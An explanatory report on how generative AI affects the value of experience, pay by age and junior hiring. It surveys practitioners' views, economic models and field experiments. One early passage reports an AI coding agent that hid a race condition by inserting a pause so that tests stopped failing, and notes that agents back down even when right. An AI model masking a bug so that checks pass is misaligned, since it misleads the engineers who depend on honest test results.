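# Generative AI and experienced workers: the value of expertise, employment and pay by age, and age discrimination

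## The debate over experience and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and other material on request. It has spread through office work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people disagree about how it affects the value of long experience. Many believe that expertise becomes more valuable when AI takes over the routine parts of knowledge work, because someone still has to judge the result. This is the grey-beard claim, after "greybeard", engineers' slang for a veteran. Others believe that AI gives newcomers what veterans took decades to learn. The answer matters for pay, hiring and dismissals. It also matters for age discrimination, since employers can value experience and still turn away people old enough to have a lot of it.

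Software engineers have argued about this the most, and a case from their work shows why it is hard to settle. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Russinovich and Hanselman of Microsoft, describes an AI coding agent (a program that takes a goal, edits code, runs the tests and tries again) working on a program that crashed now and then. The cause was a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and the outcome depends on which gets there first. The agent inserted a short pause, which stopped the crashes from appearing in tests but only hid the bug. Russinovich and Hanselman think a beginner might well accept this fix, while an engineer who knows how the program coordinates its parts would reject it and steer the agent elsewhere. The beginner can't rely on asking the agent whether it is sure, because although it backed down when an engineer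 challenged this fix, agents also back down when they are right.

The veteran's labour has become worth more if bad fixes are what costs the company money. But the graduate, on a graduate's salary, can now write code in minutes that used to take a veteran hours, and plenty of programming involves nothing as easy to get wrong as a race condition.

### Three positions

The best-known statement of the view that experience is becoming more valuable comes from Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, a method of building software in short, tested steps. In 2023, after trying ChatGPT for the first time, Beck posted that 90% of his skills had lost all their economic value and that the leverage of the other 10% had grown a thousandfold. People still repeat the line, usually without his qualifications. In *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0*, Beck says that he was extrapolating wildly from a couple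 of experiences, one of them an exercise in sharpening a sentence, and that he did not know which skills belonged in which group. In *More What, Less How*, he guesses that analysis (choosing what to build and changing it after feedback) gains value and that making a solution from scratch loses it. In an interview that Willison (2025) excerpted, Beck is more specific about the valuable skills, naming the ability to hold a vision, set milestones towards it and keep a design's complexity under control. But in December 2025 he told a conference in Sydney that no one knows yet which skills keep their value, according to LeadDev's *Nobody knows what programming will look like in two years* (2026).

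Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, proposed a mechanism in a 2024 post, "The Death of the Junior Developer", and restated it later that year in Sourcegraph's *The death of the stubborn developer*. Any sizeable project breaks down into small, self-contained tasks, such as updating a set of tests, and larger tasks that combine the small ones into something that works. Companies give the small tasks to juniors. Yegge argued that by May 2024 language models could do most of these, which left people with planning and coordination, which companies do not normally give to juniors. Yegge (2024), in *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned*, compares the senior engineer to a cook promoted to master chef over a staff of robots, and says that a bad cook with the same robots would produce a big bad meal. He thought other professions were going the same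 way. In the extracts from the post that BMann Consulting published, a law firm needs senior associates to write the prompts and review the output, but has little left for junior associates to do. These are anecdotes, and Willison (2024) pointed out that Yegge was building an AI coding assistant at the time, but added that the anecdotes matched what he had seen himself.

Russinovich and Hanselman use "AI boost" for the advantage senior engineers gain because they can steer and check an agent's work, and "AI drag" for the burden on beginners, who cannot. Their main example is a Microsoft project in which seven part-time engineers produced a consumer-ready preview in ten weeks, with more than 110,000 lines of code, 98% of it AI-generated. No team of beginners attempted the same project, so it provides little evidence of how much of the speed came from the engineers' experience. Russinovich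 and Hanselman also warn that companies that hire seniors and automate junior work will eventually run out of seniors. They propose that companies keep hiring beginners and pair them with trained mentors.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter describe a similar case outside software in *Mid-career to senior workers could have an important AI advantage* (University of Sydney, 2025), which reports what leaders in several industries told them. The head of a South American creative agency said that senior staff keep re-prompting until the answer is right, while juniors copy the first answer and think they have finished. The observation is plausible, though leaders are senior themselves and so have some reason to rate senior staff highly.

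Andy Kelk, who has spent twenty-five years building technical organisations, holds that AI makes expertise common. In *Your engineers aren’t afraid of AI. They’re afraid of becoming junior again*, a Web Directions preview of his June 2026 talk in Melbourne, he argues that companies paid extra for people who wrote code well because the skill was hard and therefore scarce. Once a tool can write in thirty seconds what took hours, companies no longer have that reason to pay extra, however good the engineer still is. Kelk grants that architecture, mentoring and technical strategy still need accumulated wisdom, which puts him closer to Beck than the slogans suggest. Both think that only part of a veteran's skill has become less valuable, but they differ on how much of a veteran's salary was paying for that part.

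Yegge seemed to change sides in early 2025. In *Revenge of the junior developer*, he reports that juniors were taking up AI far more eagerly than seniors, some of whom had never touched it. Juniors also cost less, so he argues that a company cutting staff to pay for AI would keep them. This argument rests on willingness and price, and doesn't require juniors to have a veteran's judgement. It is also hard to square with his own estimate that one busy coding agent does the work of roughly one extra junior developer for $10 to $12 an hour, which would make juniors cheap to replace. If the argument holds, the veterans at risk are those who refuse to use AI. He had partly conceded this in the Sourcegraph post, where he called "junior" the wrong label after meeting one company whose seniors refused the tools and another whose juniors did.

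Some people argue more directly that AI helps beginners. Stannard's *There Has Never Been a Better Time to be a Junior Developer* describes coding assistants as an equaliser for juniors who practise deliberately, and an MIT scientist writing in Fortune (2025) says that people with less experience benefit most from AI tools. But a beginner who improves by a third may still produce less than a veteran who improves by a tenth. The MIT scientist advises pairing juniors with veterans, who know how the institution works.

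A third group thinks experience is safe only until AI acquires judgement too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compares the present to a period in chess when a person checking a computer's moves could beat either a person or a computer alone. Computers then improved until the person added nothing. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he expects software engineering to follow the same course and warns that the current phase may be "very brief". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said on a podcast in February 2026 that engineers still had to understand the principles underneath their code, but that this would not matter in a year or two. Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, also reports that Cherny had not edited a line of code by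 hand since November but still checked what Claude wrote.

In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, Drago describes how this might happen inside a large company. The company first stops replacing entry-level staff who leave, because agents do their work for less and no one has to be fired. Better agents that need less supervision then take over the work of the layer above. Eventually the remaining employees slow the agents down, and a recession or a bad quarter gives management a reason to cut jobs. The process continues up the hierarchy until it reaches the executives. Drago has since marked the essay as out of date, and he lists things that could slow the process, including regulation, sceptical managers and senior jobs that depend on prestige or personal relationships. In the early stages of this scenario, junior employment falls while senior employment holds steady, which the grey-beard claim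 also predicts. That pattern in employment figures is therefore not enough by itself to show whether senior workers have a lasting advantage or will simply be replaced later.

The chess comparison may not hold for design decisions. Chess has fixed rules, and every game ends with a result a computer can learn from, whereas a company that picks the wrong design may not find out for years, and then may not know why. But confident statements about what AI cannot do have held up poorly in this debate. At the end of 2024, Yegge ridiculed the idea that agents could take over a whole project and wrote that nobody had launched a usable general-purpose agent. Within months he was running two coding agents in parallel. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. People still direct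 and check much of this work, and agents still make mistakes and cut corners.

An engineer disagrees with the forecasters for a different reason in *The greybeards' edge was never typing*, arguing that a company will always need a person who can be responsible when something goes wrong, because AI cannot be, however convincing it becomes. Even if that is true, whoever holds the post is accountable, and a company could give it to someone with five years of experience as easily as to someone with thirty.

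Beck's short essay contains all three positions. He writes that a tenth of his skills became more valuable, that anyone could now put words together about as well as he could, and that ChatGPT was improving faster than he was, so being overtaken was "a matter of time".

### Four meanings of "experienced"

Most people in this debate conflate four things: experience (years in a line of work), tenure (years with one employer), seniority (rank on a job ladder), and age. Studies often use one in place of another because all four rise together in a conventional career.

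Age, experience, tenure and rank can differ widely in the same person. A 55-year-old who was a nurse for thirty years might have started a first programming job last year, on a team whose 32-year-old lead has written code at the same company since the age of 22. The lead has ten years of programming experience, ten years of tenure and the higher rank. The career changer is 23 years older but has only about a year of programming experience and tenure. If AI rewards programming experience, the lead benefits more, and a study that used age to measure experience would rank the two in the wrong order. The kind of experience also matters. If the company makes hospital software, thirty years of nursing could provide the judgement that both the AI agent and the team lead lack.

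Some reporting also conflates age with experience. In China, where many workers fear dismissal from the age of 35, Huxiu's *35岁职场人，又好找工作了？* (2026) (roughly, "Are 35-year-olds finding jobs easily again?") describes a market that has swung back towards the over-35s. But the recruitment figures it cites are about experience. More than 70% of positions asked for at least three years of experience, which a 26-year-old can have, and positions for people with less than a year fell by about 20%. The recruiters and founders in the article mostly recognise the difference, saying that age is no advantage in itself and that experience becomes a burden for people who will not use AI.

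In *The hidden cost of replacing junior engineers with AI* (Korny, Allison and Murphy), Sean Murphy, a Silicon Valley consultant, also treats experience and age as the same thing. He says that older, more experienced engineers get better results from AI because they spot poor architecture as well as simple errors, and that companies now keep them and replace junior engineers. He calls this the first "reverse age discrimination" he has seen in Silicon Valley in 40 years. But a company that selects engineers for their ability to judge architecture is selecting for experience, and it favors older engineers only because they tend to have more of it. The same company might still reject a 55-year-old career changer because of their age.

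### What AI takes over, and from whom

Codified knowledge is what people have written down and can teach from texts or procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down, such as knowing which of two sound plans will fail. Language models learn largely from text, so they should be strongest on codified knowledge, and experienced workers whose advantage was remembering the manual have probably lost that advantage. Dealing with the race condition takes both kinds of knowledge. Any good textbook explains why adding a pause does not fix one, but it takes practice to suspect one from the way a particular program misbehaves.

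Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the time to write it down. In the conversation with Korny and colleagues, Jeff Allison recalls engineers who wanted to reuse a colleague's circuit or code and had to ask its designer about details the designer had left undocumented to meet a shipping date. Murphy adds that in a fast-changing field people share much of what they know through conversations, emails and informal briefings, and he thinks this keeps it out of a model's reach. But AI may be able to reach more of it than he suggests. Munis reports that by February 2026 Claude could already work with email, Google Docs and the messaging service Slack, where much of a company's supposedly unwritten knowledge is written down. What people learn by watching a colleague or by being wrong is harder to collect, but the forecasts of Amodei and Cherny in effect assume that AI will acquire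 that too.

AI substitutes for workers when it lowers demand for them and complements them when it raises that demand. It can make workers more productive without complementing them. A Beijing recruiter in the Huxiu article says that screening CVs for a project once took five junior researchers and two consultants, and now takes an AI agent and two consultants. AI has clearly substituted for the researchers. The consultants get through more work, but there are still two of them, so it is unclear whether AI has complemented them. If cheaper screening brings in enough new clients, the firm will want a third consultant. Otherwise, it may need only one. Economists use formal models to work out when each outcome follows.

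### How researchers measure exposure to AI

To test these claims across an economy, researchers use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most of these scores are based on O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time needed for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. In the commonly used version of the score, a task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and zero otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three need only the model, four need extra software and three are out of reach, would score (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 0.5. Its score would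 be 0.3 if the tasks needing extra software counted as zero, and 0.7 if they counted fully. The same job can therefore look lightly or heavily exposed, depending on assumptions about tools that mostly did not exist in 2023.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, measured each occupation's exposure to AI through the abilities it requires. They chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and asked online workers which of 52 human abilities each application related to. An occupation's exposure score is an average over those abilities, weighted by how much each matters in the job. They deliberately left open whether AI would replace or assist those abilities.

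The Anthropic Economic Index records what people do with AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match conversations with the model to O*NET tasks and classify them as automating or augmenting. A conversation counts as automating if the user hands the task over, and as augmenting if the user works through it with the model, learns from it or has it check something. They classified 43% of conversations as automating and 57% as augmenting. This comes closer to the distinction between substitutes and complements, but it describes what users do, while employers decide about jobs. For example, a senior engineer who hands over a chore to free an afternoon counts as automating.

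A high AI exposure score doesn't predict whether an occupation will lose or gain jobs. It may mark work that AI could do but employers haven't yet handed over, or work in which AI takes over the tedious tasks and customers buy more of what remains. A more basic problem for studying experience is that the scores are assigned to occupations, so a veteran software developer and a recent graduate in the same occupation get the same score.

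## What economic models predict for experienced workers

Unlike exposure scores, economic models can distinguish experienced workers from recent graduates in the same occupation, because they specify what each worker knows and which tasks require that knowledge. The models' predictions for experienced workers differ mainly because of their assumptions about which tasks AI will take over, how much it will improve and how much more work customers will buy.

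### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of the day on routine procedures that computers later took over. According to *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million between 1980 and 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The opposite happened to stock and inventory clerks, whose number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

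Autor and Thompson's model of automation and pay makes two assumptions. People can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and whoever holds a job must be able to do every task in it that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies for the job. When software takes over the easy tasks, the same people qualify but each produces more, which raises pay. When it takes over the hard tasks, people with less expertise also qualify, and their entry lowers pay.

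An insurance claims adjuster might spend 60% of working hours looking up policy wording and 40% judging who is liable in disputed cases. If AI does all the looking up, each case takes 40% of the time it used to, and the adjuster can handle 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as many. Insurers may also want more cases handled once each costs less. For example, they might investigate small claims that they used to pay without question. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures this response. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about e%.

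If the adjuster's wage stays fixed, labour is the only cost, and the price of handling a case falls with the cost, to 0.4 of its old level, then the number of cases grows by a factor of 0.4^(−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each case needs 0.4 of the labour it did before, so headcount becomes 0.4 × 0.4^(−e), or 0.4^(1−e), of its old level. At e = 0.5 this is 0.63, so more than a third of the adjusters lose their jobs. At e = 2, insurers need two and a half times as many adjusters.

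Assuming a fixed wage makes sense if insurers can easily find more adjusters. Autor and Thompson instead assume that the supply of each kind of expertise is fixed, so pay has to adjust. If the same adjusters now handle 2.5 times as many cases, the price per case must fall to 2.5^(−1/e) of its old level before insurers will buy them all, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Revenue per adjuster becomes 2.5^(1−1/e) of what it was, a rise of 58% at e = 2 and a fall of 60% at e = 0.5. Experienced workers therefore gain only if e is above 1, which Autor and Thompson's model assumes. They concede that saturated demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell, though it would not by itself explain why the clerks' pay rose.

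If AI instead judges liability and people handle the policy wording, each adjuster handles only 1.67 times as many cases (1/0.6), but far more people can do the job. It no longer requires someone who has seen hundreds of disputes, only someone who can find a clause in a document, which includes call-centre staff, recent graduates and most other office workers. Experienced adjusters can keep their jobs, but at a clerk's wage, because they now compete with all these people. If that competition cuts pay by 40%, a case costs 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of what it did, and headcount becomes 0.6 × 0.36^(−e) of its old level. Headcount stays the same at e = 0.5 and grows 4.6-fold at e = 2.

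In the formal model, AI masters an occupation's tasks in order from easiest to hardest. Pay in the occupation rises while AI masters the easier tasks, then drops abruptly to the wage for unskilled work once AI masters the hardest one. An experienced worker's rising pay today would therefore fit both Beck's view that some expertise has gained value and Amodei's view that the gain is temporary.

Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 US occupations, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment over a decade. The data end before generative AI, and they measure the expertise that tasks require, which younger workers may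 also have. They also cannot show precisely how much of the change in pay went to workers who stayed in an occupation. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson say that automating simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers". The loss of those workers alone can raise an occupation's average pay, even if no experienced worker earns more.

### How many people one expert can serve

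In 2000 Luis Garicano proposed a model of companies as hierarchies of knowledge. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) extended the approach to cover who takes which position and what each earns. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to an expert. If each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share z of them, and the expert spends a fraction h of a day on each problem passed up, then each worker uses h(1−z) of the expert's day. One expert can therefore serve 1/(h(1−z)) workers.

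With h = 0.1 and z = 0.6, one expert can support 25 workers. If an AI assistant raises z to 0.9, one expert can support 100. The best expert's knowledge then reaches four times as many people, which should raise that expert's pay. But a company with 1,000 workers now needs only 10 experts instead of 40. Unless it grows to 4,000 workers, the other 30 need other work. The model therefore predicts a growing gap among veterans as well as between veterans and juniors.

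The calculation also assumes that the remaining problems take no longer than the old ones, but AI probably removes the easy problems first. If the problems that still reach the expert take four times as long, h rises to 0.4 and the expert is back to serving 25 people.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use this framework to study AI that can do a worker's job unaided. If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the most knowledgeable people gain because they can supervise cheap AI agents. The least knowledgeable lose because they compete with those agents and have to turn to less able experts for help. If the AI knows as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable gain from cheap expert advice, and the most knowledgeable still gain by handing routine work to AI. The competent experts in between are likely to lose, because AI can replace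 their advice. AI that can only assist people helps the least knowledgeable most, but the economy produces less than it would with AI that works alone.

Even the best experts keep their position only if they know something that AI doesn't. Suppose problems are ranked from easy to hard, and an expert can solve the easiest 95 of every 100. If an AI solves the easiest 90, it passes the other ten to the expert, who solves five of them. But if the AI solves the easiest 98, the expert can't solve either of the two that remain. The formula still gives 500 as the number of agents this expert could serve, but it makes sense only if the expert knows more than whoever is asking. This expert does better to return to ordinary production work and ask the AI for advice.

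Real knowledge has several dimensions, however, and *The Turing Valley* (2024) models it that way. In its model, a person and an AI can each solve problems that the other can't, and together they can solve some that neither can solve alone. The last two problems in every 100 might depend on a client's history that nobody wrote down. A veteran who remembers it is still useful, even if the AI has more knowledge in every other area. But one such veteran could serve those 500 agents, so the knowledge could remain valuable while very few people earn a living from it.

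### Skills that go out of date

Ladder models treat a skill as obsolete only when machines can do the task. Skills can also lose value because the technology they apply to loses value. V. V. Chari and Hugo Hopenhayn set out the standard model of this in 1991. In their model, people learn one technology by working with it when young and are skilled only in that technology when old, while better technologies keep arriving. Old skills lose value gradually because skilled and unskilled workers in the same technology need each other. An ageing technology with many experts still attracts some beginners, and its experts can do well for years.

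In 2020, David Deming and Kadeem Noray described the return to experience as a race between learning on the job and obsolescence. Suppose a worker gains the same amount of skill each year, while 5% of what they have already built up goes out of date. After thirty years, the worker has about twice as much useful skill as after ten. If 20% goes out of date each year, the worker has only 12% more after thirty years than after ten. Faster change therefore reduces a veteran's advantage over a mid-career worker, even if both still know more than a beginner.

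AI raises the rate of obsolescence more for some skills than for others. It can make fluency in a programming language much less valuable without reducing the value of knowing a particular client's habits. Kogan and colleagues, cited by Autor and Thompson, found that earlier technologies eroded the value of existing expertise most among older and higher-paid workers.

Older workers who retrain have less time to earn back the cost. Suppose a course costs $60,000, including lost earnings, and raises pay by $8,000 a year. With a 3% interest rate and retirement at 65, the extra pay is worth about $157,000 today to a 35-year-old but only $56,000 to a 57-year-old. The course is therefore worth its cost only to the younger worker, even if both learn equally well. Experienced workers also tend to give up higher earnings while they study.

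But if AI or another technology makes the new skill obsolete after only eight years, the 35-year-old also gets $56,000 from it. Very fast change makes long courses a bad investment at every age and removes much of the older worker's disadvantage in retraining. Short, cheap training can still be worthwhile for both workers.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Many people expect the decline in junior hiring to eventually make today's experienced workers more valuable, since they will become scarce if companies stop training replacements. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that current experts use AI well because they spent years developing their judgement, and that AI lets their successors skip those years.

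The shortage of seniors would take a long time to arrive. Suppose it takes ten years to train a senior, 5% of seniors retire each year, and newly trained people normally replace them exactly. If companies halve their junior hiring today, the number of seniors doesn't change for ten years. It then falls slowly, to about 80% of its original level after another ten years. Someone who is a senior at 35 could benefit for much of their career, whereas a 55-year-old would probably retire before the shortage began.

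Besides cutting junior jobs, automation can damage the supply of experts by changing whom juniors work for, according to the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026). Each novice works under one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Novices compete for the best mentors but can offer only their labour in exchange for training, because they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill that no lender can repossess. When machines take over some of that labour, the best experts need fewer novices.

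Suppose the best expert in a town has a skill of 100 and used to take ten novices, but takes only six after automation. The other four go to an expert with a skill of 60, who previously couldn't profitably hire anyone. All ten novices still have jobs, and total output rises at first because a second expert is now producing. But the next generation's average skill is 84 instead of 100. In this model, automation lets less accomplished experts hire novices, and the economy later grows more slowly as a result.

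Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves enough supervision time, because the best experts can then take on more novices and their knowledge spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but notes that there is little data on where the displaced juniors go. Some press reports describe graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them.

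### What using AI does to the veteran

Experts can lose skill as well as fail to pass it on. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is the extent to which the worker relies on AI, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill, which is also their output without AI. The tool adds α whoever uses it. It adds βS because its results improve with the user's judgement, and γ reflects the fact that people hand over the most suitable tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, while advising a client on strategy is the reverse. Skill changes over time according to

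dS/dt = κ[M(1 − u) − S]

where M is the most skill the worker could reach and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill eventually settles at M(1 − u), so an analyst who uses AI for half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets u at 0.26, while a worker planning ten more years would choose 0.14. If the worker starts at full skill and u stays at 0.26, the output equation implies that the worker at first produces about 22% more than before. Skill then falls by about a quarter, and output ends up roughly 6% below where it would have been without AI, probably after the manager has left. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when such a choice leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than having no AI.

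In this model, veterans can keep their advantage longest in the work where AI helps beginners most. If β is well below 1, beginners gain most from AI. For some values of α, they come to depend on it and lose their skill completely, while veterans hardly use it and keep theirs. If β is above 1, the most skilled workers gain most from AI, so they use it most and lose the most practice. Workers with equal potential then converge on the same level of skill, and the veterans' lead disappears.

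A worker close to retirement also has a short horizon, so by the same logic they should use AI heavily and worry little about losing skill. That could suit a 63-year-old well, unless their employer cuts the job and the next employer tests candidates without AI.

Some evidence suggests that experts can lose skill quickly. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% over the three months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the doctors' skill would have recovered. Catrinescu's model assumes that using AI always reduces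 skill and never builds new skills, such as spotting AI's mistakes. It also leaves out the labour market, so it does not predict what workers would be paid for the skill they keep.

### A forecast that turns against seniors

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a company with juniors and seniors. Juniors do tasks that require codified knowledge, and seniors do tasks that require tacit knowledge. AI speeds up both but helps more with codified tasks, so the company first needs fewer juniors. Meanwhile, AI vendors keep building into their models tacit knowledge that many companies share. The company then moves tasks from seniors to juniors who use AI and cost less than half as much, so seniors become a smaller share of the staff.

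Catrinescu sets the productivity gain at 49% for juniors and 19% for seniors once adoption is complete, figures chosen to match published experiments. If the amount of work is fixed, those gains alone reduce the need for juniors by 33% and for seniors by 16%. Most of the other inputs are assumptions. Codified tasks make up half of all work in 2022, and 40% of work is specific to the company, so vendors can't learn it elsewhere. Each year vendors codify a tenth of the remaining shared tacit work, while 3% of codified work becomes tacit again as products and rules change. Seniors cost €85,000 a year and juniors €36,000, before employer charges. In the baseline, the company learns nothing from its own seniors' corrections to AI output.

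| Scenario in Catrinescu's model | Lowest point for junior jobs, against 2022 | Number of seniors halves | Junior share of staff in 2035 (58% in 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −19%, in 2027 | 2051 | 66% |
| Company feeds seniors' judgement into its AI | −11%, in 2027 | 2037 | 75% |
| More capable AI | −35%, in 2027 | 2039 | 63% |
| More capable AI that takes on more of each job | −52%, in 2027 | 2034 | 60% |
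| Work changes twice as fast | Still falling in 2052 | Not by 2052 | 59% |

The agreement on 2027 means little, because Catrinescu imposed the adoption curve that produces it. The dates for seniors depend on how fast vendors and companies codify tacit knowledge, which nobody has measured. The model also predicts that the number of seniors will fall by 7% to 14% by mid-2026, whereas US payroll data show senior employment flat or rising in comparable occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to companies holding on to staff and to growing demand. In the model, companies already shed surplus seniors only gradually, but growth in demand is left out. The model assumes a fixed amount of work, which corresponds to e = 0 in the claims-adjuster example, the harshest case for jobs. It also fixes wages, so it cannot show whether seniors would accept lower pay to keep their jobs.

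Catrinescu says the least tested assumption is that AI acquires tacit ability from people who practise without it and face the consequences, and that using AI displaces this practice. Catrinescu cites as evidence Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions and an important source of training material for early models. New questions fell by 78% in the year to December 2025. This shows that practice moved away from the forum, but coding agents continued to improve, so they must have been learning from something else. Catrinescu accepts that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, as they often are with code, but expects this to fail for judgements whose results are ambiguous and slow to appear. If vendors cannot codify those judgements, juniors lose ground permanently, seniors keep their jobs and the reversal never happens.

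In the model, seniors benefit from a shortage of juniors only if AI doesn't take over seniors' work faster than they retire. In the baseline, a team that had ten seniors in 2022 needs 7.2 by 2035 but has only 6.8, because too few juniors have trained up to replace those who retired. Seniors are then scarce, though there are a third fewer of them than in 2022. If the company has fed its seniors' judgement into its AI, the team needs only 5.0 seniors and has 5.5, which is too many even though the company trained few replacements.

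In this model, companies can keep producing senior workers by giving juniors some of the hard work that AI cannot do. Giving them a fifth of this work raises the rate at which they become seniors from 36% to 59% of its 2022 level by 2035. But the company loses quality equal to about 4% of its work each year, and a manager who plans only three years ahead has little reason to accept that loss.

### What would tell the models apart

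A fall in junior employment fits nearly all of these models, so it does little to show which is right. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a more specific test, a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined needing extra capacity for either standardised tasks or tasks requiring judgement. Managers given the tasks requiring judgement were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. This favours models in which AI takes over particular tasks. If AI reduced junior hiring only by making juniors more productive, the kind of task should not have mattered. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, though by less than their hiring of juniors, whereas Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase. Actual hiring may differ from these expectations.

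Researchers can learn more from pay and employment together than from either alone. Autor and Thompson's model predicts that if AI removes the simple tasks from an occupation, pay will rise and employment will fall relative to other occupations. If AI removes the expert tasks, pay should fall while less experienced people move in. If pay and employment both fall, that would suggest weak demand. Researchers would need to follow the same experienced workers over time, since average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people leave.

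The knowledge-hierarchy model predicts that a few veterans will oversee much larger teams, of people or AI agents, and that their pay will rise relative to that of other veterans. If obsolescence is the main force, the pay gap between workers with thirty years' experience and those with ten should narrow, especially among workers whose knowledge concerns tools that AI has replaced. Testing Ide's account requires data on which firms and mentors juniors end up with. Caosun and Aral suggest studying AI outages, when heavy users should perform worse than they did before they had the tool.

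In the reversal Catrinescu predicts, junior employment should stop falling when workplace adoption of AI levels off, and senior employment should decline afterwards. Within an occupation, seniors should lose their jobs sooner at companies that record their corrections and use them to improve AI. Catrinescu expects that researchers will be able to test this order with payroll data by 2028.

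## Experiments on who gains most from AI assistance

Researchers can test one prediction of these models without payroll data. Giving beginners and veterans the same AI tool should narrow the gap in their output if the tool supplies knowledge that only veterans have, and widen it if the tool mainly rewards judgement. Several teams have given AI tools to some workers before others and compared their output. Most found that the gap narrowed, a result called the levelling effect. But most of these experiments used AI models that are now several generations old, and some counted anyone with more than a year in the job as experienced.

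### Where beginners and weaker workers gained most

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions about business software by online chat. The software company introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies for the agents to send, edit or ignore. Some agents received it months before others, which made it possible to compare agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour and reached 2.5 after two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

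Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison. But the estimated gain was larger when Brynjolfsson and colleagues based the comparison on when each agent's team started using it. Gains were largest for the least skilled agents at a given tenure and for the newest agents at a given skill level. Agents with more than a year's tenure resolved no more problems an hour than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied.

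The company trained the assistant on its best agents' chats, so weaker agents were probably receiving something close to the best agents' answers. The weaker agents' wording also became more like that of the best agents. This is a real case of a company feeding its experts' judgement into its AI, as in one of Catrinescu's scenarios. The best agents gained little from the assistant. They followed more of its suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay their best workers for the training data they provide.

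The assistant sometimes failed, creating a test similar to the outage test that Caosun and Aral propose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite of what Caosun and Aral's model predicts. During the failures, agents still worked faster than they had before the assistant was introduced. Those who had followed it most closely kept the largest gains, so they had apparently learned from it. However, this is only weak evidence about whether veterans' skills would decay, because beginners had the most to learn.

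*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised test of a similar tool that Alibaba ran in early 2024. Of the 5,940 agents in the test, who handled returns, refunds and other problems with online orders, 2,895 got an assistant that proposed a diagnosis and a solution. These agents identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Ratings improved most for agents whose ratings had been low before the test. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem.

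All the Alibaba agents had been in the job for less than a year, so even the top fifth were newcomers. AI can therefore make skilled workers perform worse even when they have little experience. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the top agents handled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly.

A writing experiment produced similar results. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave half of them ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time and wrote documents that graders scored 18% higher. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that people who had scored lower at the start improved most. The paper also describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group.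 In another experiment it describes, Cruces and colleagues gave AI to adults solving a business problem, which closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between those with and without education beyond high school.

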